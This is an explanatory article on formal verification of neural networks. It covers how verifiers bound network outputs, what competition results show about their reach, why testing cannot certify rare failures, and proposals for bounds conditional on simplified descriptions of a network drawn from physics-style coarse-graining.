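# Formal safety guarantees for neural networks, and whether bounds conditional on an effective description can be made rigorous

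## What is a formal guarantee about a neural network?

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. A formal guarantee about one is a theorem that bounds some measured behaviour of the network, either for every input in a stated set or with a stated probability. Computer scientists have proved such theorems about ordinary software for decades. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the practice to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short routine always finishes and returns the factorial of its input. Turing could compare his routine with a mathematical definition of the factorial, but nobody has such a definition of a cat in a photograph or a good translation from English to Hindi, which is usually why people train a network for the job. Guarantees about networks therefore concern narrower properties that someone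 can write down, such as that a robot's controller never steers right when there is an obstacle to its right, or that a classifier keeps its answer when an image gets slightly brighter.

### Networks and specifications

A trained network is a fixed function f from lists of numbers to lists of numbers, built up in layers. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers W, called the weights, adds constants b, and usually applies a simple non-linear function to each result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. A two-layer network that applies ReLU only after the first layer computes f(x) = W₂·ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the input, while the weights stay the same. Large language models have more complicated layers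 and vastly more weights, but they are also fixed functions, which take a text and return a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

A specification is the precise statement to prove. It has three parts: a set or distribution of inputs, an observable (a number computed from the network's outputs or activations) and a limit on that number. For example, a specification for the network f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) could cover inputs between −1 and 1, with the output as the observable and an upper limit of 3. This specification is true, because f never decreases as x grows and f(1) = 3. With a limit of 2.5 it would be false, because the input 0.9 gives 2.8, which is a counterexample.

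Albarghouthi's more realistic example comes from work by Katz and colleagues in 2017 on a network that advises an aircraft how to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. The network scores five options (left, right, strong left, strong right, do nothing), and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. One specification covers every situation in which the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away while the aircraft is fast. The observable is the score for doing nothing, which must be at most 1,500. Even with a proof of this, the aircraft might still turn, because another option could score lower. Albarghouthi is among the researchers who think writing the right specification is harder than proving that a network meets it.

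### For every input, on average, or with high probability

Guarantees that sound alike can differ greatly in strength, depending on their quantifiers. Here g(x) is the observable on input x, c is the limit, S is a set of inputs and D is a distribution over inputs.

| Guarantee | Form | Source of randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | g(x) ≤ c for every x in S | none |
| Average-case | the mean of g(x), for x drawn from D, is at most c | the input |
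| Probabilistic, over inputs | g(x) ≤ c with probability at least 1 − δ, for x drawn from D | the input |
| Probabilistic, over tests | with probability at least 1 − α, the limit computed from the tests is correct | the sample of test inputs |
| Probabilistic, over outputs | for a given x, a sampled output breaks the limit with probability at most δ | the model's own sampling |
| Probabilistic, over weights | with probability at least 1 − δ over randomly drawn weights, g(x) ≤ c for every x in S | the weights |

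Suppose g is 1 when the network does something disastrous and 0 otherwise, and one input in a million leads to disaster. Then an average-case guarantee with a limit of 0.000001 is true, but a worst-case guarantee with any limit below 1 is false. The difference hardly matters if inputs arrive at random and the harm is small, but it matters a lot if an attacker can search for a bad input and send it as often as they like.

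Language models also introduce randomness because they usually sample each output from a distribution. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled output shows a given behaviour, and they find many queries for which it is small but not zero. A prompt that the model refuses on most attempts can therefore still produce the behaviour on a later one. One can also take the elicitation probability as the observable and seek a worst-case bound on it.

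Probabilistic guarantees are easiest to misread when the randomness is in the weights. Much of the theory of very wide networks describes them at random initialisation, before training. A theorem that holds for nearly all random draws of the weights may fail for a trained network, because trained weights are not a typical random draw.

### Verifiers and certificates

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries to prove or refute the specification. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a verifier as sound if all its proofs are valid and all its counterexamples are genuine, and as complete if it finds a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. Soundness alone is not enough, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. People often accept an incomplete verifier to save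 time, and its failure to prove a specification then doesn't show that the specification is false. But a verifier must be sound for its proofs to count as guarantees. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines how soundness can fail because of the numerical details of the network that actually runs.

A certificate lets someone check a guarantee without repeating the search that produced it. For example, factoring a large number may take years, but anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying the factors. Jason Gross makes the same distinction for neural networks in an interview with Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, where he measures a proof by the time it takes to check, not the time it took to find. In control engineering, a certificate is often a function on a system's states whose values satisfy inequalities that together imply safety. *Training with Hard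 Constraints* (2026) trains a neural network to be such a function. The training loss adds up upper bounds on how badly the inequalities fail over whole regions of the state space, so a loss of exactly zero proves that they hold everywhere, not just at sampled points.

### Why testing cannot rule out rare catastrophes

If proofs are this much trouble, why not just test? Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, and testers draw n inputs independently and see no failure. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

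(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula for samples larger than 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. For smaller samples, the exact equation gives a slightly lower figure. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports an upper limit of 0.139 after 0 false alarms among 20 components, where 3/n would give 0.15. It restricts the claim to the kinds of component in the sample.

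Certifying very low failure rates in AI systems by testing alone is impractical. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, and deployed models at billions of queries a day. Even 3,000 tests without a failure leave a failure rate of one in a thousand possible, which would mean a million failures a day at a billion queries a day. Certifying a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion tests without a failure, or about 95 years at one test per second. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached the same conclusion about conventional life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

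A company that already serves billions of requests a day could plausibly run a language model three billion times, but someone or something has to judge each output. A judge that misses half of all failures doubles the upper limit on the failure rate, and a judge that raises one false alarm per million outputs leaves 3,000 false alarms for people to sort out. The limit also applies only to the distribution that the testers sampled. If users change their habits, or an attacker searches for inputs that cause failures, the three billion clean samples may have little bearing on the new failure rate.

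Testing is more useful than its harsher critics allow. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 clean prompts are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% at 95% confidence. Rarer harms are harder to test for. 520 clean prompts shift the odds between a rate of one in a thousand and a rate half as large by a factor of only 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence. Kaur, a researcher at a security firm, also points out that a skilled search for failures can provide much more evidence than passive sampling. In her invented example, a campaign draws harm from unsafe models 90% of the time and from safe ones 10% of the time, so a single campaign that finds no harm provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 clean prompts. This calculation requires knowing those percentages, and it is hard to see how anyone could know them for a failure that nobody has seen.

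Two recent methods get more out of the same tests. Jones and colleagues measure elicitation probabilities on a small set of queries and extrapolate the largest of them to a much bigger set. When they forecast misuse at 90,000 queries from 900, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but they assume a shape for the tail of the distribution, so they are not guarantees. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Their algorithm tracks an upper limit on the chance that the next session shows a kind of failure that the testers have not yet seen. The developer may check the limit after every session and stop whenever it is low enough, and the stated confidence still holds. The randomness is in the test samples, and the basic theorem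 assumes a fixed deployment distribution from which the testers can draw (an extension allows for known differences between test and deployment). The 3/n arithmetic still applies, because a system with a single failure mode of probability ε produces n clean sessions with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ.

### What a guarantee can be conditional on

Nearly every guarantee has an "if" in front of it. The condition may concern:

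- **An input set.** If each pixel of an image is within 0.1 of its value in a given photograph, the classifier gives the same label to both.
- **An input distribution.** If future coding tasks come from the same distribution as the test tasks, the chance of a new kind of failure is below 1%.
- **A model of the world.** If certain random equations correctly describe how a vehicle moves, the controller reaches its goal without a collision with probability at least 95%.
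- **A description of the network itself.** If ten directions in the network's activations determine a risk score to within 0.01, the score stays below 0.1 on every input in the set.

For large models, the central question concerns conditions about the network itself. An effective description is a simpler account of the network, and a conditional bound is one that assumes the description holds. The phrase "conditional on an effective description" comes from Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*. They want to show that, under that assumption, the details the description leaves out can change an observable only by a small, known amount. They think a probabilistic version is achievable but would prefer a strict one.

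The reason to use a description of the network, rather than its weights alone, is mostly that working from the weights can take too much computation. Gross's example is a tiny network that picks the largest of several numbers. Running it on every possible input takes about a minute for four numbers, but for twenty it would take roughly as much computing power as training GPT-4. Proofs that avoid running every input have a different problem, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, explains in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. Such a proof must account for every way parts of the network could interact, including interactions that do nothing of interest, and each one adds a worst-case error term that loosens the bound.

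A description with ten variables is much easier to prove things about than a network with billions of weights, but those proofs apply to the network only if the description fits. Whether ten directions determine the risk score on a stated input set is a mathematical question about fixed weights, so it has a definite answer, unlike whether next year's users will resemble this year's, which no proof can settle. Discharging the condition means proving that the ten directions do determine the score, which might be as hard as the direct proof that the description was supposed to replace.

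### Where descriptions of a network come from

Many candidate descriptions come from mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to infer the algorithm a network runs from its weights and activations. They look for features, which are activation patterns that represent something recognisable, and circuits, which are groups of connected components that carry out a step of the computation.

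A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network used to find features. It takes the list of activations at one point in a model, expands it into a much longer list with only a few non-zero entries, and then approximately rebuilds the original activations from those entries. Each entry of the long list is a candidate feature. Longer lists give more detailed features. Greenspan and colleagues describe a single "scientist" feature that splits, in larger autoencoders, into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer.

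A transcoder is built like a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the activations that enter a layer and predicts the ones that leave it. It therefore imitates what the layer computes, whereas a sparse autoencoder only re-expresses existing activations. If researchers replace a model's layers with transcoders, they get a network whose steps are easier to follow.

Both tools are trained to reduce their average error over a large body of text, which makes them good at typical inputs but does not bound their error on unusual ones. Greenspan and colleagues complain that current interpretability tools are designed for accurate reconstruction or human readability and cannot guarantee anything about what they miss. A worst-case bound would require controlling the part they miss.

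## How do verifiers prove bounds on a network, and how far do they reach?

Most verifiers do without an effective description. They start from the weights and work out, layer by layer, how large or small each number in the network can become over a whole set of inputs. Their basic techniques are interval propagation, linear relaxation and branch-and-bound, and a network with two inputs is enough to show how each works:

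h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂,

where x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1. The observable is y, and the verifier has to find an upper limit on it. The true maximum is 2, which the network reaches at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, for example.

### Interval propagation

The simplest method tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each number. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLU, h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, so their sum y lies between 0 and 4. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, and the result is sound, since y never exceeds 4.

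The upper bound of 4 is also twice the true maximum. For y to reach 4, h₁ and h₂ would both have to be 2, but h₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and h₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. Intervals record the range of each number but not the fact that the numbers depend on the same inputs.

This loss compounds with depth. Suppose a layer replaces two numbers p and q with p + q and p − q. Two such layers give 2p and 2q, so numbers that start between −1 and 1 end up between −2 and 2. But the intervals double in width at every layer, so after two layers they run from −4 to 4. After ten layers, the true range is −32 to 32, while the intervals run from −1,024 to 1,024.

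### Linear relaxation

A verifier can do better if it keeps each number as a formula in the inputs. Multiplying by weights and adding are exact in this form, so only the ReLU needs an approximation. Let z be the number that enters a ReLU, and suppose the verifier knows that z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU changes nothing, and if u is at most 0, it always outputs 0. Units like these are called stable. An unstable unit has a range that crosses zero, and there the verifier bounds the ReLU from above by the straight line through its two endpoints:

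ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2, the line is z/2 + 1. Applying it to both units gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The two x₂ terms cancel, which intervals could not capture, so the limit drops from 4 to 3. The remaining error comes from the lines. For instance, at z = 0 the line gives 1, but the ReLU gives 0.

Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 never rises above the ReLU, so it gives a lower bound. Choosing α = 0 for both units gives y ≥ 0, which is the true minimum, while α = 1 gives only y ≥ 2x₁ ≥ −2. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

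Some verifiers use zonotopes instead of lines. They write every number as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared variables, each between −1 and 1. As *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains, this form also passes through the weights exactly and needs an approximation only at unstable ReLUs. The verifier adds a new variable for the error at each of these ReLUs. In the example, y becomes x₁ + 1 + (e₁ + e₂)/2, where e₁ and e₂ are the two error variables. So y lies between −1 and 3, which is the same upper limit as before but a worse lower limit than the 0 from plain intervals. A large network can add thousands of error variables. Albarghouthi describes heuristics that limit their number, which makes the calculation faster but less precise.

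Relaxed bounds still get looser with depth. For a unit whose range runs from −u to u, the line overshoots the ReLU by as much as u/2. If errors in earlier layers double the range the verifier calculates for this unit, the maximum overshoot doubles too. Wider ranges are also more likely to cross zero, so the verifier treats some stable units as unstable.

### Branch-and-bound

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 2.5. The relaxed limit of 3 is too weak to prove this, so the verifier splits the problem into cases according to the sign of a number that enters a ReLU, and then calculates a new bound for each case:

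- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0, and the line for h₂ gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2. This case needs no further work.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. With the line for h₂, the limit is still 3, so the verifier splits this case again.
  - If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then y = 2x₁ ≤ 2.
  - If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

Every case ends at 2 or less, which proves the specification and also gives the true maximum. Two units have four sign combinations, but the verifier needed only three cases because one bound covered two combinations. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) points out that verifiers can in principle settle such questions exactly for any network made of straight-line pieces.

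A network with n unstable units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Many combinations never occur, and good bounds settle huge groups of them at once, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Depth makes this worse because it loosens the bounds, which then settle fewer groups and force the verifier to split more.

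A verifier can also split the input ranges. In the example, halving the range of x₁ lowers the relaxed limit from 3 to about 2.67. Splitting works well for a controller with five inputs but is infeasible for an image with 150,000, because halving every range once would produce 2¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ pieces.

Much of the recent progress comes from handling the cases more efficiently. α,β-CROWN uses the sign conditions of each case to recompute its bounds and processes many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, uses a technique from logic solvers to record failed combinations of signs and avoid repeating them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition to α,β-CROWN that removes the parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample. The addition cut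 the running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

### The size of networks that verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, has compared verifiers since 2020. Researchers and companies propose benchmarks, which are sets of instances, each with a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets nothing if it runs out of time. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and the main track had 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. It solved 94% of the instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its two developers had an AI system, Claude Code, write over two months, came second with 92% and no wrong answers.

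The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues report.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences for a chatbot | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classification with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
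| Image classification, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classification, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classification, VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. Four tools proved at least 15 of the 18 specifications for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any for the quadrotor controller, which has 275 parameters. The VGG-16 specifications allow changes to a given image, in some cases to a single pixel, which probably leave most ReLUs stable. The quadrotor specifications cover whole regions of possible positions and speeds. Difficulty also depends on how the weights express a function. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks to compute the same function with more unstable units, which makes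 the same specification harder to prove.

People chose these tasks with a competition's time limits in mind, so the 94% is not a success rate for neural networks in general. The transformer and CIFAR-100 tasks are harder than a random sample would be, because the α,β-CROWN team removed images that a basic version of its method could already verify.

Some of the networks were also trained to be easier to verify. In certified training, the developer adds a calculated worst-case bound to the training loss, so that the network learns weights for which bounds that take little compute are tight. This lowers accuracy, as the six networks in another 2026 benchmark show. One of them classifies 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN can also prove that the answer stays correct when every pixel value changes by up to 2 on a scale of 255. A wider version is more accurate,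 at 85.4%, but the share with a proof falls to 60.3%, and the share of instances that α,β-CROWN can't settle in 1,000 seconds rises from 6.6% to 14.3%. When the allowed change is 8 instead of 2, accuracy drops to about 57% and the share with a proof to about 35%.

### Whether the reported proofs are sound

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but VNN-COMP doesn't yet require certificates for proofs. The organisers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer. Two benchmarks are designed to catch false proofs. One encodes logic puzzles with known answers as networks, and the other hides counterexamples where the usual search methods tend to miss them. Even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer on the second benchmark.

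Some of the results counted as proofs were not intended as proofs. SobolBox samples and optimises over inputs, and reports that a specification holds if no violation is possible within the range of outputs it finds. Its developer says these results are unsound, but they still counted as 115 solved instances on ACAS Xu, with no penalties.

On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. The α,β-CROWN team had already removed the images for which it could find counterexamples, so this benchmark is unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Its 200 proofs might all be valid, but the competition provides little evidence either way.

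Rounding errors also cause difficulty. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke a specification's limits by up to a small tolerance, so in principle two tools could give opposite answers and both be right. Since 2026, a counterexample overrules another tool's proof only if it exactly satisfies the conditions when the organisers run the network in a fixed software environment. In borderline cases, the verdict still depends on which software they use.

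### What transformers add

Language models are transformers, which differ from simple ReLU networks mainly in their attention layers. An attention layer calculates a list of numbers from each of two tokens, multiplies the lists entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for how much the first token should draw on the second. A function called softmax turns a token's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the layer uses these weights to average information from the other tokens. Transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides the result by the standard deviation.

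Each of these steps causes problems for a verifier. The scores contain products whose factors both vary with the input. If two numbers between −1 and 1 are always equal, their product is never negative, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1.

Softmax weights sum to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. If two scores each lie between −1 and 1, either weight can be anything from 0.12 to 0.88, but interval bounds treat each weight separately and so allow both to be 0.88 at once. If both tokens carry the value 10, the weighted average is exactly 10, but intervals allow anything from 2.4 to 17.6. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) avoids much of this loss of precision by writing all the weights in terms of the same variables, which preserves the relationship between them when the verifier subtracts one from another.

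Layer normalisation has bounded outputs, even though it divides by a number that may come close to zero. Before the layer's learned rescaling, the outputs have mean zero and their squares sum to at most d, the number of outputs, so none can exceed √(d − 1). That is about 28 for the smallest version of GPT-2, where d is 768. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this bound to stop errors from growing without limit through the layers. However, the bound doesn't shrink with the input set, so by itself it helps little with a specification about small changes. The paper also uses a polynomial version of zonotopes that keeps the products in attention exact, except where layer normalisation comes first, as it does in GPT-2.

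The transformers in VNN-COMP avoid some of these difficulties. The α,β-CROWN team limited them to two or three layers and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which in a trained network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds fixed numbers. α,β-CROWN still failed to settle 77 of the 200 instances within 100 seconds each, with input changes of at most 1 on the scale of 255.

Published results for actual language models mostly cover single components or short lists of prompts. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves bounds for OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 one layer at a time, as part of a comparison with replacement networks. The inputs are sentences in which synonyms may replace words. Ten words with five options each make almost ten million sentences, so instead of listing them, the method uses the region that each word's synonyms span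 in the space of token embeddings (the lists of numbers the model uses to represent tokens).

Ladner and Althoff would like to carry this region through the whole model, but verifiers don't yet scale that far. Instead, Ladner and Althoff build a new region at each layer around the activations that actual inputs produce, and prove a bound there. The new region isn't guaranteed to contain the activations of every sentence in the original set, so each bound is a worst-case guarantee about one layer, and the bounds don't yet combine into a guarantee about GPT-2 as a whole.

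Exact proofs are possible for individual prompts. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses exact arithmetic to check a circuit at the scale of GPT-2 on each prompt in a finite list. For each prompt, it can also calculate how far the circuit's final activations can shift before its answer changes. These proofs don't cover prompts outside the list.

### Randomized smoothing

Another kind of certificate avoids the inside of the network altogether. Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier with a new one that adds random noise to the input many times and returns the original classifier's most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the original classifier gives that answer with probability p > ½, then the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

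σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

from the input. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the distance is about 1.16.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates a lower limit on it from random noise samples, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, then p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified distance is about 3.8σ. The method only has to run the network, so it works for much larger classifiers than branch-and-bound does.

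The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, however, and a tiny change to the input may still change the original classifier's answer. More noise gives larger distances but makes the images harder to classify. The distances are also small when spread over a whole image. In an image with 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, a distance of 1.16 allows every value to change by only 0.003.

### Small perturbations, aircraft and harmful requests

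Most of the image specifications in VNN-COMP concern tiny neighbourhoods of particular images. One benchmark, based on indoor robots, tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 of a degree. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 specifications.

Specifications for aircraft and control tasks can cover a much larger range of inputs, because a few physical quantities describe the whole situation. In one set of control problems with two to six such quantities, the specification covers every state within fixed bounds, and α,β-CROWN settled all 12 instances. Verifiers have also become much faster at these tasks. When Katz and colleagues first verified the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 instances on the same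 networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

The benchmark closest to chatbot safety uses sentences, some of which ask a chatbot whether it is human and others of which ask for medical advice. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters sorts the lists into two classes. For each sentence, the benchmark includes the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains the lists for a set of generated rewordings. A verifier must determine whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The classifier does so in 418 of the 1,080 boxes and fails somewhere in each of the other 662. The proofs don't cover Sentence-BERT, so a new rewording may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

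A proof that a language model never helps with an attack would have to cover a far larger set of inputs. GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ full-length texts, and an attacker can choose any of them. Most of these texts are far from any prompt that a verifier has covered.

The specification would also need an observable for "helps with an attack", which nobody has a formula for. A second network could score the answers, but the proof would then bound only that network's score. The model also writes its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. To bound the score of a 500-token answer, a verifier would have to follow the set of possible texts through 500 runs of the model. In Ladner and Althoff's work, verifiers could not yet follow a set of sentences through one run of GPT-2.

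## What does a bound conditional on an effective description say?

Some researchers hope to get around these limits by proving a bound on a simpler object and transferring it to the network. Let f(x) be the observable for the actual network on input x, and let g(x) be the value that an effective description predicts for it. A worst-case conditional bound has two premises:

1. g(x) ≤ b for every x in the input set S.
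2. |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ e for every x in S.

Therefore f(x) ≤ b + e for every x in S, because f(x) exceeds g(x) by at most e. In the earlier example of ten directions that determine a risk score to within 0.01, a proof that the predicted score never exceeds 0.09 would show that the actual score never exceeds 0.1.

The logic is simple, and all the difficulty is in proving the premises. Premise 1 concerns only the description, which may be small enough for existing verifiers to handle. Premise 2 concerns the network with all its weights, and discharging the condition means proving this premise.

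This may not save any work, as two extreme descriptions show. If g is the network itself, then e is zero, but premise 1 is the original problem. If g predicts 0.05 for every input, premise 1 is trivial, but e has to be as large as the network's biggest departure from 0.05, and finding that is about as hard as the original problem. A useful description lies in between and makes both premises easier to prove than the specification itself, but there is no guarantee that one exists. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) similarly warns against judging simplifications by their error alone, since a model with only one possible state can have a low error and carry no information.

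Verifiers also simplify when they replace a ReLU with straight lines, but each line lies above or below the ReLU by construction, so the simplification comes with an error bound. Interpretability researchers usually fit their descriptions to data, which gives them an average error instead. Suppose the average gap between f and g is 0.001 over some distribution of inputs. By Markov's inequality, the gap exceeds 0.01 on at most 10% of inputs. To lower that bound to one in a million by the same argument, the average gap would have to be 0.00000001.

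### Coarse-graining in physics

Greenspan and colleagues hope to control the gap with renormalisation, a family of methods that physicists use to replace a detailed description of a system with a coarser one that makes the same large-scale predictions.

A simple example is a model of a magnet as a long row of spins, which are tiny magnets that point either up (+1) or down (−1). Each spin tends to align with its two neighbours. The correlation between two spins is the average of their product, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are unrelated. If neighbours have a correlation of 0.9, spins two places apart have a correlation of 0.9² = 0.81, because they influence each other only through the spin between them.

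The physicist then removes every second spin, a step called coarse-graining. The remaining spins again form a row in which only neighbours interact, but the correlation between neighbours is now 0.81. Next, the physicist rescales by treating the wider gap as the new unit of distance, so that the new row has the same form as the old one and differs only in the strength of its interaction. Repeating both steps gives correlations of 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03. After five rounds, only one spin in 32 remains, but the description of the short row is still exactly right in its predictions about those spins.

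Physicists call an interaction strength a coupling, and they track how couplings change from round to round. A quantity that grows under coarse-graining is called relevant, and one that shrinks is called irrelevant. After ten rounds, a quantity that halves each round has shrunk to less than a thousandth of its original size, and one that doubles is 1,024 times as large. The cutoff is the finest scale the description still includes, which in the row of spins is the distance between remaining neighbours.

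The row also has a property that Greenspan and colleagues call hierarchical conditional independence. Once you know the two remaining neighbours of a removed spin, the other remaining spins give you no more information about it. More generally, the coarse variables summarise everything that connects the fine detail in one region to distant regions. If a system has this property, fine detail can have large effects far away only through the coarse variables.

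Most systems are less convenient. In a square grid, each spin has four neighbours, and removing a spin creates new interactions among those four. Greenspan and colleagues point out that simple removal in two dimensions gives an exact description with long-range interactions. A physicist can delete these interactions, but then the description is no longer exact. Physicists have proved that the discarded detail has little effect in some idealised systems, and they rely on measurements for others.

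### What the proposal for networks would require

A renormalisation scheme for a neural network would take a set of features, a scale that orders them from coarse to fine, a cutoff on that scale, and one or more observables, each with a largest acceptable change (the error budget). It would return a smaller set of features, ranked by relevance to the observables, and a bound on the influence of everything below the cutoff. This bound would supply premise 2. For instance, a scheme might rank directions by how much the activations vary along them, keep the top ten, and prove that the others change the risk score by at most 0.01.

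It isn't clear what the scale should be. Magnets have a built-in notion of distance, but networks have several candidates for scale, such as the length of text over which a feature stays active. The clearest case is probably a diffusion model, which generates an image from noise in steps and determines the overall composition before the textures. The noise level is then a natural scale, though Greenspan and colleagues regard even this as an analogy with physics. *Renormalization Redux*, an earlier online essay about the same idea, leaves open what would count as a local interaction in a network and whether there is a natural cutoff.

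Greenspan and colleagues distinguish the cutoff set by training, which is the finest structure the network has learned, from the cutoff set by a researcher's tool, such as the number of features in a sparse autoencoder. They want the tool's resolution to match the network's. A deliberately coarser description is still legitimate if the bound accounts for the detail it omits.

The property they most want is separation of scales: fine detail can vary within some range without moving a chosen observable by more than a stated amount. Let c be the retained variables, r the neglected ones, and X(c, r) the observable. The description predicts X(c, 0). There are at least two versions of the claim:

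- **Probabilistic.** Given c, the difference between X(c, r) and X(c, 0) is at most ε, except with probability δ over r.
- **Strict.** The difference is at most ε for every r in a stated range.

Greenspan and colleagues treat the probabilistic version, a claim about the joint distribution of variables across scales, as their minimum, but they would prefer the strict version. Only the strict version implies premise 2 as written above, and only if its range includes every r that an input in S can produce. The probabilistic version also needs a source of randomness, which for a single trained network would normally have to be the inputs.

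So far this is a research agenda, without a theorem for a realistic network or a finished tool. Greenspan and colleagues propose, as future work, a toy model of renormalisation (probably a network trained on artificial data with a known hierarchy) and a general tool for extracting descriptions at several scales from real models. They expect separation of scales to hold in toy models and under restricted conditions, but accept that guarantees may weaken in realistic settings or that the tools may need too much compute to run on the largest models. In the meantime, researchers could perturb the neglected directions and measure how much the observable changes. That would be a useful check, but like any other test, it can miss rare failures.

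### A thousand neglected directions

The difference between the probabilistic and strict versions can be enormous. Suppose a description leaves out 1,000 directions, each with a weight of 0.01 and an activation of either +1 or −1. Together they shift the observable by

r = 0.01 · (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀₀₀), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1.

If all the signs are positive, the shift is 10. A worst-case bound that uses no further information about the signs therefore needs e = 10.

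If the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, most of the contributions cancel. Each has a variance of 0.0001, so the variance of the sum is 0.1 and its standard deviation is √0.1, or about 0.32. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, limits the chance of a shift larger than 2 in either direction to

2 · exp(−2² / (2 · 0.1)) = 2 · exp(−20),

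which is about 4 in a billion.

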